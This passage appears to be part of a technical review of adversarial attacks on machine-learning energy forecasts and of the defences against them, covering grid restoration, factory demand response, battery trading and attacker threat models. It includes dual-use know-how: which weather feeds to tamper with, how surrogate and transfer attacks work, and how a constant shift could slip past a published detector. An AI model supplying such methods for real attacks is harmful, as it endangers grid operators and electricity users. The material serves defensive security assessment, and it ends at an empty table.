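An operator has much less room for error when restoring power after a blackout. Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025) examined this case in *Cyber Resilience of Three-phase Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration under Sparse Adversarial Attack*, later revised as *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*. Their sparse attack changes only the weather inputs with the largest gradients, which the attacker computes exactly or estimates from queries. This attack caused much larger forecast errors than PGD, partly because PGD could change only one weather variable, even if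 another mattered more.

The simulated network is a standard test feeder with 123 nodes, which the operator splits into four microgrids. Each microgrid starts around a single grid-forming inverter, which sets the voltage and frequency. The operator then connects more loads and power sources in up to four stages. The other inverters deliver a fixed output planned from the load forecast, so the grid-forming inverter must make up any difference between the forecast and the actual load.

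Chao and colleagues falsified the forecasts at seven nodes, planned the restoration, and then tested whether the plan could supply the actual load. The table shows some of the stages.

| Microgrid and stage | Load in the plan | Actual load | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microgrid 1, stage 1 | 631 kW | 634 kW | 3 kW | Worked |
| Microgrid 4, stage 1 | 648 kW | 669 kW | 21 kW | Worked |
| Microgrid 4, stage 2 | 2,822 kW | 2,844 kW | 22 kW | Failed |
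| Microgrid 2, stage 3 | 3,004 kW | 3,013 kW | 9 kW | Failed |
| Microgrid 3, stage 3 | 1,469 kW | 1,475 kW | 6 kW | Failed |

Microgrid 4 didn't fail with a gap of 21 kW in the first stage, but microgrid 3 failed in a later stage with a gap of only 6 kW, so the size of the forecast error doesn't explain which stages failed. In the first stage, the grid-forming inverter can use its full capacity. In later stages, the simulation also limits how much the inverter's output may change between stages, because connecting too much load at once could make the frequency fall too far.

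The researchers modeled frequency only through this limit. They didn't simulate how the frequency would change after a failed stage, so the results show that a plan broke a rule meant to protect the frequency, not that the frequency collapsed.

In the revised version, changing four to eight inputs was enough to make stages fail, and 81% of the load in microgrid 4 remained without power, probably because a failed stage also prevents later ones from starting.

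However, a gap of 22 kW is only 0.8% of the load. That is smaller than the ordinary error of the Swiss load models, and forecasts for a few buildings are usually much less accurate than forecasts for a whole country. On these figures, the plan would often fail even without an attack, but Chao and colleagues don't test this because they assume that the clean forecast is exactly right.

Demand after a blackout is also hard to predict, because heaters, fridges and air conditioners all start together. The study represents this surge with

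P(t) = P₀ · (1 + a · e^(−(t − t₀)/τ))

where P₀ is the normal load, t₀ is the time of reconnection, a is the size of the surge and τ is how quickly it fades. For homes reconnected in the morning, a is 1.33 and τ is 11.5 minutes. Demand therefore starts at 2.33 times its normal level and is still about 1.5 times normal after 11.5 minutes. An error of a few per cent in these assumptions could matter as much as the attack.

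The pass-or-fail test also makes the result look more dramatic. In stage 2, microgrid 4 needed 22 kW more than planned, and the grid-forming inverter's output rose by 21 kW. By the study's figures, the plan failed because of about 1 kW. An operator on site could postpone reconnecting one small building and continue.

### Price forecasts that are wrong but harmless

Manipulated price forecasts affect businesses that shift their electricity use to cheaper hours, a practice called demand response. Kortmann and Cramer's mirror attack, which makes cheap hours look expensive, cost a factory more than their untargeted attack did, even though it changed the price forecast much less. A small scheduling example shows how a smaller change in the forecast can cost more.

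Suppose a factory has to use 4 MWh over four hours and can run at any level between 0.5 and 1.5 MW. The actual prices are €40, €60, €100 and €80 per MWh. At a steady 1 MW, the electricity costs €280. If the factory schedules its production by the forecast, it runs at full power in the two hours with the lowest forecast prices.

| Price forecast (€ per MWh) | Mean absolute error | Power used (MW) | Actual cost |
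|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 60, 100, 80 (correct) | €0 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €240 |
| 90, 110, 150, 130 (all €50 higher) | €50 | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | €240 |
| 100, 80, 40, 60 (mirrored) | €40 | 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5 | €320 |
| 40, 71, 100, 69 (two hours change places) | €5.50 | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | €260 |

Raising every price by €50 causes the largest forecast error and no loss at all. The factory's total consumption is fixed, so adding c to each price adds the same amount to the cost of every possible schedule:

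Σ (P_t + c) · p_t = Σ P_t · p_t + c · Σ p_t

The last sum is always 4 MWh here, so the cheapest schedule stays the cheapest. The mirrored forecast has a smaller error but reverses the order of the hours, so the factory pays €40 more than if it had ignored prices.

The attack in the last row is the most efficient. An average error of €5.50 reverses the price order of the second and fourth hours and costs the factory half of its €40 savings. If the attacker had moved these two prices by €9 instead of €11, their order would have stayed the same and the factory would have lost nothing.

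The same logic applies to Kortmann and Cramer's factories, which have more constraints, such as ramp limits and limited product storage. Their scheduling problem is a linear program, meaning that its costs and limits are all linear. The solution normally lies at a corner of the set of possible schedules, so the schedule stays the same under small price changes and jumps to another corner under larger ones.

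The researchers tested this on the German market in November 2024. For a factory with 50% spare production capacity, demand response cut electricity costs by 8.3% without an attack. With 5% spare capacity, it saved only 3.2%. They measured the attack by the share of these savings that survived:

Savings kept = (steady cost − cost under attack) / (steady cost − cost without attack)

At an attack rate (ε) of 0.1, factories kept about 90% of their savings under the mirror attack. Kortmann and Cramer chose this rate because larger changes to the inputs looked conspicuous. At 0.5, the mirror attack eliminated the savings of the most flexible factories, while the untargeted attack left them with more than 70% of their savings. Factories with more spare capacity had more money at risk, but at moderate attack rates all factories kept almost the same share of their savings.

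They then modelled four industrial processes that use electricity to split or refine materials. The table gives the results for the month under the mirror attack.

| Process | Savings without attack | Loss at ε = 0.1 | Loss at ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | €81,000 | €2,900 | €60,400 |
| Chlorine | €9,000 | €600 | €8,000 |
| Aluminium | €305,000 | €16,800 | €401,500 |
| Hydrogen from water | €896,000 | €40,900 | €785,500 |

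At the lower rate, the losses were between 4% and 7% of the savings. The hydrogen plant still lost about €41,000 in a month because a 100 MW plant buys so much electricity. At the higher rate, the aluminium plant would have done better to ignore the forecast and run steadily.

In summer, demand response remained profitable even at a rate of 0.5, but in winter the same attack reduced the savings to around zero. Solar power makes midday prices so low in summer that the mirror attack couldn't make midday look expensive.

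The 90% figure applies to one simple attack, the mirror attack, which tries to flip the whole day's prices. However, swapping only two hours' prices does considerable damage in the last row of the scheduling example. An attacker who knew the factory's constraints could look for such swaps within the same budget, and Kortmann and Cramer expect better-designed attacks to cause larger losses.

### Copying the trader's decisions

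An attacker can target the operator's decision directly by building a surrogate model of the whole process, from forecast to decision. Cramer (2024) did this in *Adversarial Attacks on Demand Side Management of a Grid-Scale Battery Storage* for a 1,200 kWh battery whose operator buys electricity when it is cheap and sells it when it is expensive. The operator forecasts the next day's prices from the forecast residual load (demand minus wind and solar output), then calculates the most profitable trades.

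The attacker knows neither the forecasting model nor the trading model. They train one surrogate to predict the operator's purchases and sales from the residual load forecasts, without predicting prices. They then use FGSM on this surrogate to find changes to the residual load that push the trades towards their historical average, because a battery that trades the same amount every hour can't profit from price differences.

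On one summer day, the battery would normally have charged between midnight and 4 am and sold power between 5 and 7 am, when prices peaked. Under one of the attacks, it charged between 6 and 7 am, at the highest price of the morning.

A surrogate might have an advantage over the exact models here. As in the factory example, the trades stay the same until a price change is large enough to alter the best schedule, so a white-box attacker who calculates how the trades respond to a tiny change in the inputs will nearly always get a gradient of zero. A surrogate trained on many past days replaces these jumps with a smooth curve, whose gradient shows which changes would eventually alter the schedule. Cramer didn't run a white-box attack for comparison, so it is unknown whether this advantage makes up for the surrogate's errors.

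The attack is black-box with respect to the models but requires a lot of other access. The attacker has to record the operator's trades for long enough to train the surrogate and then alter the forecasts on their way into the company.

Cramer simulated every day of 2019 with three types of price model. Profits fell quickly with the two neural networks and turned into losses as the attack rate rose towards 1. Many of these rates are far above the 0.1 that Kortmann and Cramer later treated as the limit for a hidden attack, although the two studies may not scale their inputs the same way.

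Profits fell much more slowly with LASSO, a linear regression that penalises large weights. Its forecasts consisted mostly of a constant that the inputs could not affect. They therefore also responded less to real changes in residual load, and without an attack the battery earned significantly less with LASSO than with either neural network.

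## Which attackers should a grid operator plan for?

Most potential attackers don't have the forecasting model's parameters, so black-box attacks are the more likely threat. But parameters can leak, and an operator can't know how closely an attacker's surrogate model will match the real one, so it makes sense to plan for black-box attackers and also test the model with white-box attacks.

### What secrecy leaves exposed

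NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* reaches the same conclusion for load forecasting, since operators often run their models on secure platforms that hide the parameters.

Hiding the parameters still leaves a lot in the open. European load data is public, and operators describe their methods. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from the Texas grid operator, lists uses of machine-learning techniques in grid operations and planning. PJM describes many of its load models as neural networks. An outsider can choose a surrogate based on this kind of information, and in published energy experiments transfer attacks added about 30% to 66% as much error as white-box attacks. (Those surrogates had the target's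 own training data, so an outsider would probably do worse.)

According to the restoration study, weather data usually comes from third-party services over external channels, often without rigorous cryptographic authentication. An attacker who tampers with the data before it reaches the operator doesn't have to break into the operator's network.

In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) consider transfer attacks the most realistic and threatening kind. They think a defender can prevent white-box attacks by keeping the model secret and most query attacks by limiting the number of queries. Neither measure stops an attacker who computes the perturbation on a different model and needs only one attempt.

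That argument only partly applies to forecasting. Fenaux and colleagues assume that the training data is usually public, which is true of national load but not of household meter readings. They also study image classifiers, where attackers can submit altered images directly, but someone attacking a forecast first has to get false values into the operator's data.

Query limits may also be less effective than they seem, because a monthly limit low enough to stop an attack could also block normal use. According to NIST, recent query attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A customer who forecasts a single series every hour sends about 720 requests a month, and one with ten series sends about 7,200.

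Fenaux and colleagues also measured how much an attacker gains from knowing whether the target has a defence, such as adversarial training. They ran nine attacks across 181 image classifiers and found that attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, undefended surrogates reduced the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 percentage points more than the best defended surrogate did. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended surrogate did better than undefended ones, but only by about 5 points.

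An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended should therefore use an ordinary surrogate unless the chance of a defence is above roughly 90%. Using a defended surrogate against an undefended model loses the attacker 49 points, while using an ordinary surrogate against a defended model loses only 5. If attackers reason this way, an operator with a defended model gains about 5 points by keeping the defence secret, and an operator with an undefended model gains nothing from secrecy. The numbers for forecasting models could be quite different.

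In the same experiments, Fenaux and colleagues found that testing a defence with only undefended surrogates could understate the damage from transfer attacks by a factor of up to 3.73. An operator that has adversarially trained its forecasting model should therefore include adversarially trained surrogates in its tests.

### Testing with the parameters

NIST acknowledges that white-box attacks rest on very strong assumptions. The main reasons to study them are to test a system against a worst-case attacker and to evaluate defences. NIST's definition covers attackers who know which defences the operator has installed as well as those who know the model.

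An operator's own data scientists can read the forecasting model's parameters, as can a contractor who maintains the model or a thief who copies a backup. An attacker with query access can try to work out information about the model from its outputs (model extraction), or train a surrogate model on those outputs and use it for transfer attacks.

Relying on a secret can be reasonable if the secret is easy to replace. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that many security systems depend on a small secret, such as an encryption key. Once the key is replaced, a stolen copy is useless. An operator whose forecasting model has been stolen can retrain it, but the new model will learn from mostly the same data and probably respond to its inputs in a similar way, so the stolen model would still be a good surrogate.

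White-box tests are also easier to interpret. Suppose a transfer attack raises a model's MAPE from 2% to only 3%. The model may be robust, or the tester may have picked a poor surrogate. If a white-box attack with the same perturbation budget raises the MAPE to 10%, the model is vulnerable and the surrogate was poor. The operator already has the model's parameters, so running the white-box test takes little extra work.

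The result is a worst case only if the attack is strong. On the foundation model TimeMoE, the query attack SimBA did more damage than the gradient attack PGD, so an operator should run both kinds and keep the worse result. The test should also limit which inputs the attacker can change. A dishonest weather vendor who knows every model parameter still doesn't control the load readings, so a test that alters both weather and load data would exaggerate the danger from that vendor.

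### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that actual attackers use much simpler methods than those researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures and misuse, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or involved gradients.

The study then examined phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep-learning detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. NIST's summary of the study describes 100 pages that were adversarial examples, whose makers had cropped, masked or blurred images instead of optimising them.

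Skilled labour can also cost an attacker more than computing does. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest to get past a phishing detector in as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted a solution first and the winners last. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. Of 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

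Evidence from other fields also supports planning for attackers who don't rely on gradients. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) reports that basic techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes gradient attacks as impractical against software that detects network intrusions, because outsiders can't see the model's gradients or easily query it. NIST describes fraudsters who tried to fool the face recognition service ID.me with masks, deepfakes and, in one case, wigs.

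Simple methods would work on energy forecasts too. In the linear Swiss example, adding 4 degrees to every temperature shifted the forecast 64% as far as the white-box attack did, and it didn't require any model. An intruder who reaches the forecasting server could overwrite the forecast instead of altering the inputs.

In reply, Nasr and colleagues agree that computing gradients is rarely the easiest way for an attacker to reach a goal, but they describe a case where it was easier. Gmail uses a model called Magika to identify the type of an attached file and route it to a suitable malware scanner. With Gmail's permission, the researchers changed 13 bytes of a malicious file and misled Magika in 90% of cases, so that the file went to the wrong scanner and could get through. Their method was largely a straightforward application of a published attack, and it replaced the laborious work of disguising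 malware by hand. The experiment shows that such an attack can work on a major production system, but not that criminals have tried one.

The lack of known incidents is also weaker evidence than it looks. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it. An attack on a forecast would be even harder to prove. Investigators can examine a phishing page afterwards, but a temperature that is 3 degrees too high looks like a bad weather forecast, and the resulting load error looks like an ordinary forecasting error. To detect the tampering, an operator would have to keep the weather data exactly as received and compare it with an independent copy.

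Someone who wants to profit from a power market might need small forecast errors that nobody notices for months, so carefully computed changes could be worth the extra effort. Such an attacker would differ from a phisher, who can send out thousands of pages and wait for one to work.

The attacks on energy systems mentioned in *Detect, Repair and Audit* fit the sceptical view better. Malware called Industroyer caused a blackout in 2016 by abusing the protocols that control grid equipment. More recently, US agencies have warned that state-sponsored attackers are exploiting programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run industrial machinery, at energy and water facilities. In both cases the attackers targeted control equipment rather than the inputs to a forecast. An attacker who can open circuit breakers has little reason to falsify temperature data. Manipulating forecasts makes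 more sense for an attacker who can't get that far into the system, or who wants money instead of a blackout.

The sceptics' argument matters more for what an operator spends on defences than for how it tests its models. A white-box test costs little, but a defence that makes every forecast less accurate costs the operator money even if nobody attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend threat models based on cost and likelihood. They also see value in defences that stop only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common.

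For example, suppose a white-box attack would cost an operator €1 million and a transfer attack €500,000, but transfer attacks are ten times as likely. Transfer attacks then account for five times as much expected loss, so a defence that stopped only transfer attacks would be worth more than one that stopped only white-box attacks.

### When the operator's model is public

The distinction between black-box and white-box attackers depends on operators training their own models and keeping them private. If an operator runs an open foundation model unchanged, attackers who know or guess which model it is can compute exact gradients on their own computers.

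Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail ran the open-source version of Magika, Google's file-type classifier. They sent a few files through Gmail, saw that it behaved like the public model, and could then treat the production system as a white-box target. An operator that publishes its forecasts might similarly reveal which model it uses, although an outsider would also need to know the inputs.

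Anyone who downloads TimesFM can run white-box attacks such as PGD on it, so an operator using the model should consider results for those attacks as well as for black-box ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on electricity data, PGD did far more damage to TimesFM than SimBA, which needs only query access. The attacker still has to know the operator's recent readings and get false values into them.

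*Detect, Repair and Audit* assumes that the attacker can query the model but cannot see its parameters or gradients, and that the defender runs a pretrained model with frozen weights. The assumption about the attacker is reasonable for TimeGPT, which customers can reach only through an API. But the study also covers TimesFM, and the assumption fails there if the weights are public and frozen, because the attacker then has them too.

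Fine-tuning a public model, or training it further on one's own data, changes its parameters. The public version is still a natural surrogate for an attacker to use, because the two models share an architecture and most of their training. NIST warns that relying on pretrained models makes organisations more vulnerable, whether they use the models directly or fine-tune them.

A hypothetical linear model shows why the attack may still work after fine-tuning. The public version has weights of 0.6, −0.3 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes them to 0.5, −0.35 and −0.05. If each input can change by at most 0.1, a white-box attacker can raise the fine-tuned model's forecast by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.35 + 0.05) = 0.09. An attacker who relies on the public weights changes the third input in the wrong direction and raises the forecast by 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.35 − 0.05) = 0.08, or 89% as much. The difference is small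 because the only weight that changed sign is small.

If an attacker computes perturbations on a public forecasting model, how much less effective they are against an operator's fine-tuned version depends on how much the fine-tuning changed the model. Light training on a few months of one utility's load would probably leave most of the input gradients similar, while long training on a lot of new data might not. An operator can measure the difference by computing perturbations on the public model and comparing their effects on both versions.

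Nasr and colleagues, who did this work at Google and Google DeepMind, point out that releasing a model also lets security researchers study real-world scenarios and develop better defences. They developed a defence for Magika that Gmail now uses. Against the defended version, an attacker with substantial resources needed to change 50 bytes to reach a 20% success rate.

### Four attackers

The table lists four kinds of attacker for an operator that runs a private model. It has separate columns for what an attacker knows and what they can change, because many experiments give the attacker both at once.

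| Attacker | Knowledge | Access | Test that represents the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Parameters, training data and possibly the defences | Internal data, perhaps the forecast itself | White-box attack, with a query attack as a check |
| Compromised supplier | Its own data feed, or the parameters if it supplies the model | That feed, or the model's software | Transfer attack through that feed only, or a white-box attack for a model supplier |
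| Service customer | The model's answers to chosen inputs | An account on the same forecasting service, but not the operator's data | Query attack within the service's limits, and a transfer attack from a surrogate trained on the answers |
| Outsider with public data | Public load and weather records, published forecasts and descriptions of the model | None to begin with | Transfer attack from a surrogate trained only on public data, and a constant shift |

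If the operator runs a public model unchanged, all four attackers can get its parameters, so the white-box test applies to all of them. Having the parameters does not affect what each attacker can change.

The service customer and the outsider can't do any harm unless they can also alter the operator's inputs, and a supplier's weather feed may be the easiest input to reach. An attacker who compromises that feed and trains a surrogate model on public data can mount a transfer attack without entering the operator's network. If the attacker also has an account with the operator's forecasting service, they can test their changes on the real model first. This combination deserves the most attention from operators that depend on outside weather data.

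How dangerous a compromised weather feed is depends on how the operator uses it. ISO New England combines forecasts from three vendors, which would dilute false data from any one of them. A test should therefore alter one vendor's data before the operator combines the forecasts. Altering the combined temperature would represent an attacker who had compromised all three vendors.

Insiders know the most about the model but have the least need for gradients, because an employee who can edit the forecast doesn't have to mislead the model. Computing a perturbation makes sense mainly for an insider who wants the model's records to look normal, with an input that looks ordinary and the output the model actually produces from it.

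Insiders may also know the grid's layout, and this knowledge made attacks more harmful in Chen and colleagues' simulations. A test of insider attacks should therefore measure the forecast error and also feed the attacked forecast into the operator's scheduling software to examine the resulting plan.

### What official guidance asks for

NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences is most useful to an operator for its advice on how to judge a defence. Researchers have often published defences that they had tested only against weak attacks, and stronger attacks later broke them. NIST therefore wants evaluations to use strong adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the defence and designs the attack around it. A vendor's claim that its forecasting model withstands FGSM doesn't meet that standard.

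The taxonomy does not cover attacks on the platforms that run AI systems, which it treats as traditional cybersecurity. An operator has to consider these as well as attacks on the model, since overwriting a forecast on the server does the same damage as misleading the model.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is more practical. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote it with eight other agencies, and the nine agencies represent seven countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment, such as power stations. The voluntary guidance asks operators to update their threat models regularly with attacks specific to AI, such as adversarial inputs and data poisoning. It recommends ATLAS, a catalogue of such attacks run by the non-profit MITRE. It also suggests regular red teaming,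 in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses.

ATLAS includes cases that resemble a transfer attack on a forecast. In one summarised by NIST, researchers trained their own copy of Proofpoint's email protection model and used what they learned to get past the real product. NIST notes that this and similar research demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

Several of CISA's other recommendations match rows of the table. It advises operators to guard against insiders by controlling who can view and change their data. It tells them to prioritize protecting network diagrams and similar engineering records, which an attacker could use to pick the most damaging load to falsify. CISA also warns that collecting operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more targeted attack.

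The guidance recommends that suppliers disclose how their products use AI, where the models come from and where they run. This matters especially for open models, because a utility that buys a finished forecasting product may not know that it contains one. The guidance also recommends contracts that let the operator switch off AI features, and rules on whether a vendor may train on the operator's data. Such training could put information about the utility's load into a model that other customers can query.

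The guidance focuses on machine learning and large language models, but it says operators may also apply it to traditional statistical models. They should do so for forecasting, because a linear regression also has input gradients, and these are easier to work out than a neural network's.

American utilities must also comply with the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). *Detect, Repair and Audit* cites research that found that utilities spend a great deal of effort preparing evidence for audits and that auditors have gaps in their knowledge of operational technology. An auditor who doesn't know control equipment well is unlikely to ask how a load model responds to a false temperature, so operators will probably have to raise the question themselves.

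## Which defences help against each kind of attacker?

Most published defences for energy forecasts have been tested only against attackers who do not adapt to the defence, although NIST recommends testing against adaptive attackers. Interpreting each result therefore requires knowing which kind of attacker the test used.

### Training on attacked data

Adversarial training changes the forecasting model itself. The attacker looks for the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the operator looks for the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low:

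min over θ of E[ max over |δᵢ| ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here E is the average over the training data. Nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly for a neural network, so the training software approximates it with an attack such as PGD. It then adjusts the parameters to predict the true values from the attacked inputs, and repeats. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which studies image classifiers, says researchers widely consider this method the most effective, and aims to reduce the resulting loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

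A linear model shows why adversarial training reduces accuracy on clean data. If the clean error is e, the worst squared error within a budget of ε is (|e| + ε·Σ|wᵢ|)², so adversarial training penalises large weights wᵢ. The linear Swiss model has weights of −60, −30 and +20 MW per degree, so an attacker who can change the temperature in each city by up to 4 degrees can shift its forecast by 440 MW. Weights of −45, −25 and 0 would give the same response when all three cities warm together, but would limit the attacker to 280 MW. This change would barely affect accuracy on clean data, because the three temperatures nearly always move together. To reduce the attacker's shift further, the model has to respond less to real weather. Heinrich and colleagues' adversarially trained CNN, for example, had 19% more error on clean wind data.

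Anand and Pappas found no such loss of accuracy on one customer's electricity load. They treat training as a game in which the operator first commits to a model, then an attacker who knows the model and the alarm threshold responds. Fine-tuning on attacked inputs lowered the MAE on clean data from 48.2 to about 46.4, which they attribute to less overfitting. However, they don't give the original model's error under the same attacks, so the gain in robustness on this dataset is unknown.

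They do give both errors for three datasets from other fields. On river flow, the error under attack fell from 12.06 to 10.10, but the clean error fell even more, from 10.62 to 7.35. The attack added 1.44 before fine-tuning and 2.75 after. Some of the apparent robustness thus came from better forecasting in general. On road traffic, the error added by the attack fell by 8%, while the clean error rose by 6%. The results for the scaling attack, which did far more damage than PGD on some datasets, cover only the original models.

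### Does training on one model's attacks stop transferred ones?

Min and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on this question, although they trained a repair network instead of the forecasting model. Their denoising autoencoder compresses and reconstructs the wind data before the LSTM uses it. They trained it in five rounds on increasingly strong attacks computed on the LSTM, with the clean data as the target output. They then tested it on those attacks and on attacks transferred from a simpler recurrent network.

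| Attack at strength 0.21 | MAPE without repair | MAPE with repair | Share of added error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.93% | 13.33% | – |
| White-box | 49.05% | 18.68% | 84% |
| Transfer | 33.82% | 24.42% | 45% |

The repair network helped against transferred attacks, but only about half as much as against white-box attacks. With repair, the transfer attack did more damage than the white-box attack at all five strengths. At the weakest strength, repair made the forecast under the transfer attack slightly worse, raising its MAPE from 13.76% to 14.29%. Part of the difference may be because the transferred perturbations changed the wind speed more. At the highest strength, they changed it by 25% on average, compared with 21% for the white-box perturbations.

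The white-box attacker in this test had the LSTM's parameters but computed the perturbation without accounting for the repair network. An attacker who also had the repair network could compute gradients through both, so 18.68% is not a worst case. Adding attacks from several surrogates to the training data might improve protection against transfer attacks, but Min and colleagues didn't try this.

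### Comparing forecasts from shortened inputs

Pretrained forecasters such as TimeGPT accept inputs of different lengths, and the detector in *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* relies on this. It splits the input window into shorter series, such as the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings, and makes a forecast from each. On clean data these forecasts usually have similar shapes. A perturbation tuned to the full window tends to affect the shorter series differently, so a low correlation between the forecasts triggers an alarm.

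The operator sets the alarm threshold using only clean data and doesn't need to change the forecasting model. The study tested the detector on transformer oil temperature, load in northern Illinois and electricity consumption in Romania. The ranges below cover the main tests.

| Forecaster | Attack | Attacks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeGPT | DGA (query) | 0–7.3% | 0–5.2% |
| Time-LLM | DGA (query) | 0.9–8.7% | 1.0–7.2% |
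| TimesFM | DGA (query) | 0–1.9% | 0–3.9% |
| TimesFM, Illinois only | FGSM, BIM and PGD (white-box) | 0–1% | 3.9% |

At a false alarm rate of 3.9%, an operator that forecasts every hour would get almost one false alarm a day. If an attacker altered one input in 1,000, there would be about 39 false alarms for every real one. About 30% of the attacks the detector missed did no harm, but one missed attack on the Illinois load tripled the MAE, from 0.406 to 1.245.

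The study also tested an "adaptive" attack that changed only 40% of the readings. The detector missed 1.0% of these attacks, compared with 1.9% of the ordinary ones. But the changes were chosen without taking the detector into account. An attacker who knew about the detector could look for a perturbation that moves the forecasts from all the shortened inputs in the same direction.

A constant shift might evade detection without any computation. If an attacker adds 100 MW to every reading, the odd-numbered and even-numbered readings rise equally. If both forecasts then rise by about 100 MW, their correlation stays the same. The study also tested two measures of distance between the forecasts, which worked at least as well as correlation, but the distance wouldn't change either. Randomly varying the sampling pattern, as the study suggests, doesn't help because every reading changes by the same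 amount.

### Detecting and repairing

An operator that rejects a suspicious input still needs a forecast, so the system in *Detect, Repair and Audit* tries to repair the input. Six small models each score a different kind of evidence, such as the time of day, the shape of the forecast, or how well the forecaster predicts the end of the input window from its beginning. A seventh model combines their scores and accepts or rejects the input. Reinforcement learning trains all seven together, with penalties for missed attacks, false alarms and delays.

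The researchers tested the system on load from regions of the PJM grid, Romanian consumption and individual Portuguese customers. They created the attacked inputs with DGA and GenIAS, a method that generates realistic anomalies. They measured performance by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of attacks caught, and has a maximum of 1. Half the test inputs were attacked, so a detector that rejected every input would score 0.67. The best version, built around Time-LLM, scored between 0.92 and 1.00. With TimesFM, the system scored only 0.78 to 0.79 against DGA on the Romanian and Portuguese data.

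Reinforcement learning contributed little to these scores. It scored 0.965 when used to combine the evidence, compared with 0.951 for an ordinary neural network.

To repair a rejected input, the system splits it into a slow trend and four levels of finer detail. It then shrinks the detail, using a similar clean window from the same customer's history as a guide. If it finds no similar window, it falls back on a persistence forecast, which assumes recent load will continue.

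Under DGA, repair reduced the squared distance between the attacked and clean forecasts by 39 to 63% for Time-LLM, but by only 9 to 45% for TimesFM. It also removed less of the distortion in the inputs during rare events (29%) than in normal conditions (62%). Nearly one in ten repairs during rare events increased the forecast error by more than 1%, and operators are likely to need the forecast most at these times. Repair also would not remove a constant shift, because it keeps the slow trend.

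The study assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works but not its exact settings. Its experiments don't test such an attacker, because neither DGA nor GenIAS uses any knowledge of the defence. The researchers also trained the detector on labelled examples of these attacks, and they ran no white-box attack.

The audit part uses a language model to search equipment logs for signs of an attack. It found 14 of 18 attacks in a simulated grid, with five false alerts in 30 days. Those attacks targeted control equipment and communications, so the result doesn't show whether an audit would find a falsified weather forecast. The system's record of each input is more useful for forecasting, because an investigator can use it to trace a market bid back to the readings behind it.

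### Secret models and switched models

Keeping the parameters secret doesn't reduce accuracy, and it forces an attacker who can't query the model to rely on transfer, which usually does less damage than a white-box attack. The training data and architecture are worth protecting too, since Baronov and colleagues advise attackers to copy both.

A moving target defence changes the model from one forecast to the next. In *MorphStrata*, Bhardwaj, Doshi and colleagues (2026) made copies of a transformer, added random noise to their parameters and fine-tuned the copies on attacked data. For each forecast, the system picks several copies at random and averages their results. On electricity load data scaled from 0 to 1, the original model had an RMSE of 0.396 under PGD at the largest budget, compared with 0.220 for the defended system with noise added to one part of the network. Adding noise to all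 the parameters gave 0.217, so the choice of part didn't matter much here.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from switching, because the copies had adversarial training against the type of attack used in the test and the original model had none. On household appliance data, the pool's error stayed near 0.08 whether the attacker could change each input by a tenth or by half of its range. A model that mostly ignored its inputs would do the same, and the results tables don't include errors on unattacked data, which could rule this out. Bhardwaj and colleagues leave attacks designed for the pool to future work. Training the pools took 6 to 91 times as long as training one model, though never more than three hours.

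If an operator switches between models, an attacker can target the average of several models. Suppose the operator picks one of three linear models at random, with weights of (0.7, −0.4, −0.2), (0.5, 0.1, 0.3) and (−0.1, −0.6, 0.2). The attacker can change each input by 0.1 and wants to raise the forecast.

| Model used to compute the attack | Average shift in the forecast |
|---|---|
| The model in use, if the attacker knows which it is | 0.103 |
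| The average of all three | 0.077 |
| One of the three, chosen at random | 0.026 |

Switching between models removes three-quarters of the attack's effect when the attacker has only one of the models, but only about a quarter when they have all three. An outsider could train several surrogates to approximate the pool's average. Copies of a single model would probably resemble one another more than these three do, so switching between them would offer less protection.

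Switching has also been tested on detectors of false grid measurements, which are classifiers rather than forecasters. In *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025) had ten such detectors vote, and the pool caught 94.2% of attacks designed to evade the original detector. Four fixed defences, including two kinds of adversarial training, caught none when the attacker had their latest parameters. This comparison favours the pool because its attacker had access only to the original detector, so the 94.2% measures resistance to transferred attacks.

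Detection rose above 99% when the operator also changed the electrical properties of some power lines, which makes an attacker's knowledge of the grid outdated. In one setting this raised generation costs by only 0.1%. Forecasting has no equivalent defence, because an operator can't change how demand responds to temperature.

### Protecting the data and limiting the damage

Measures outside the model often depend less on what the attacker knows about it. The table compares them with changes to the model.

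| Defence | Transfer attacker | Query attacker | White-box attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
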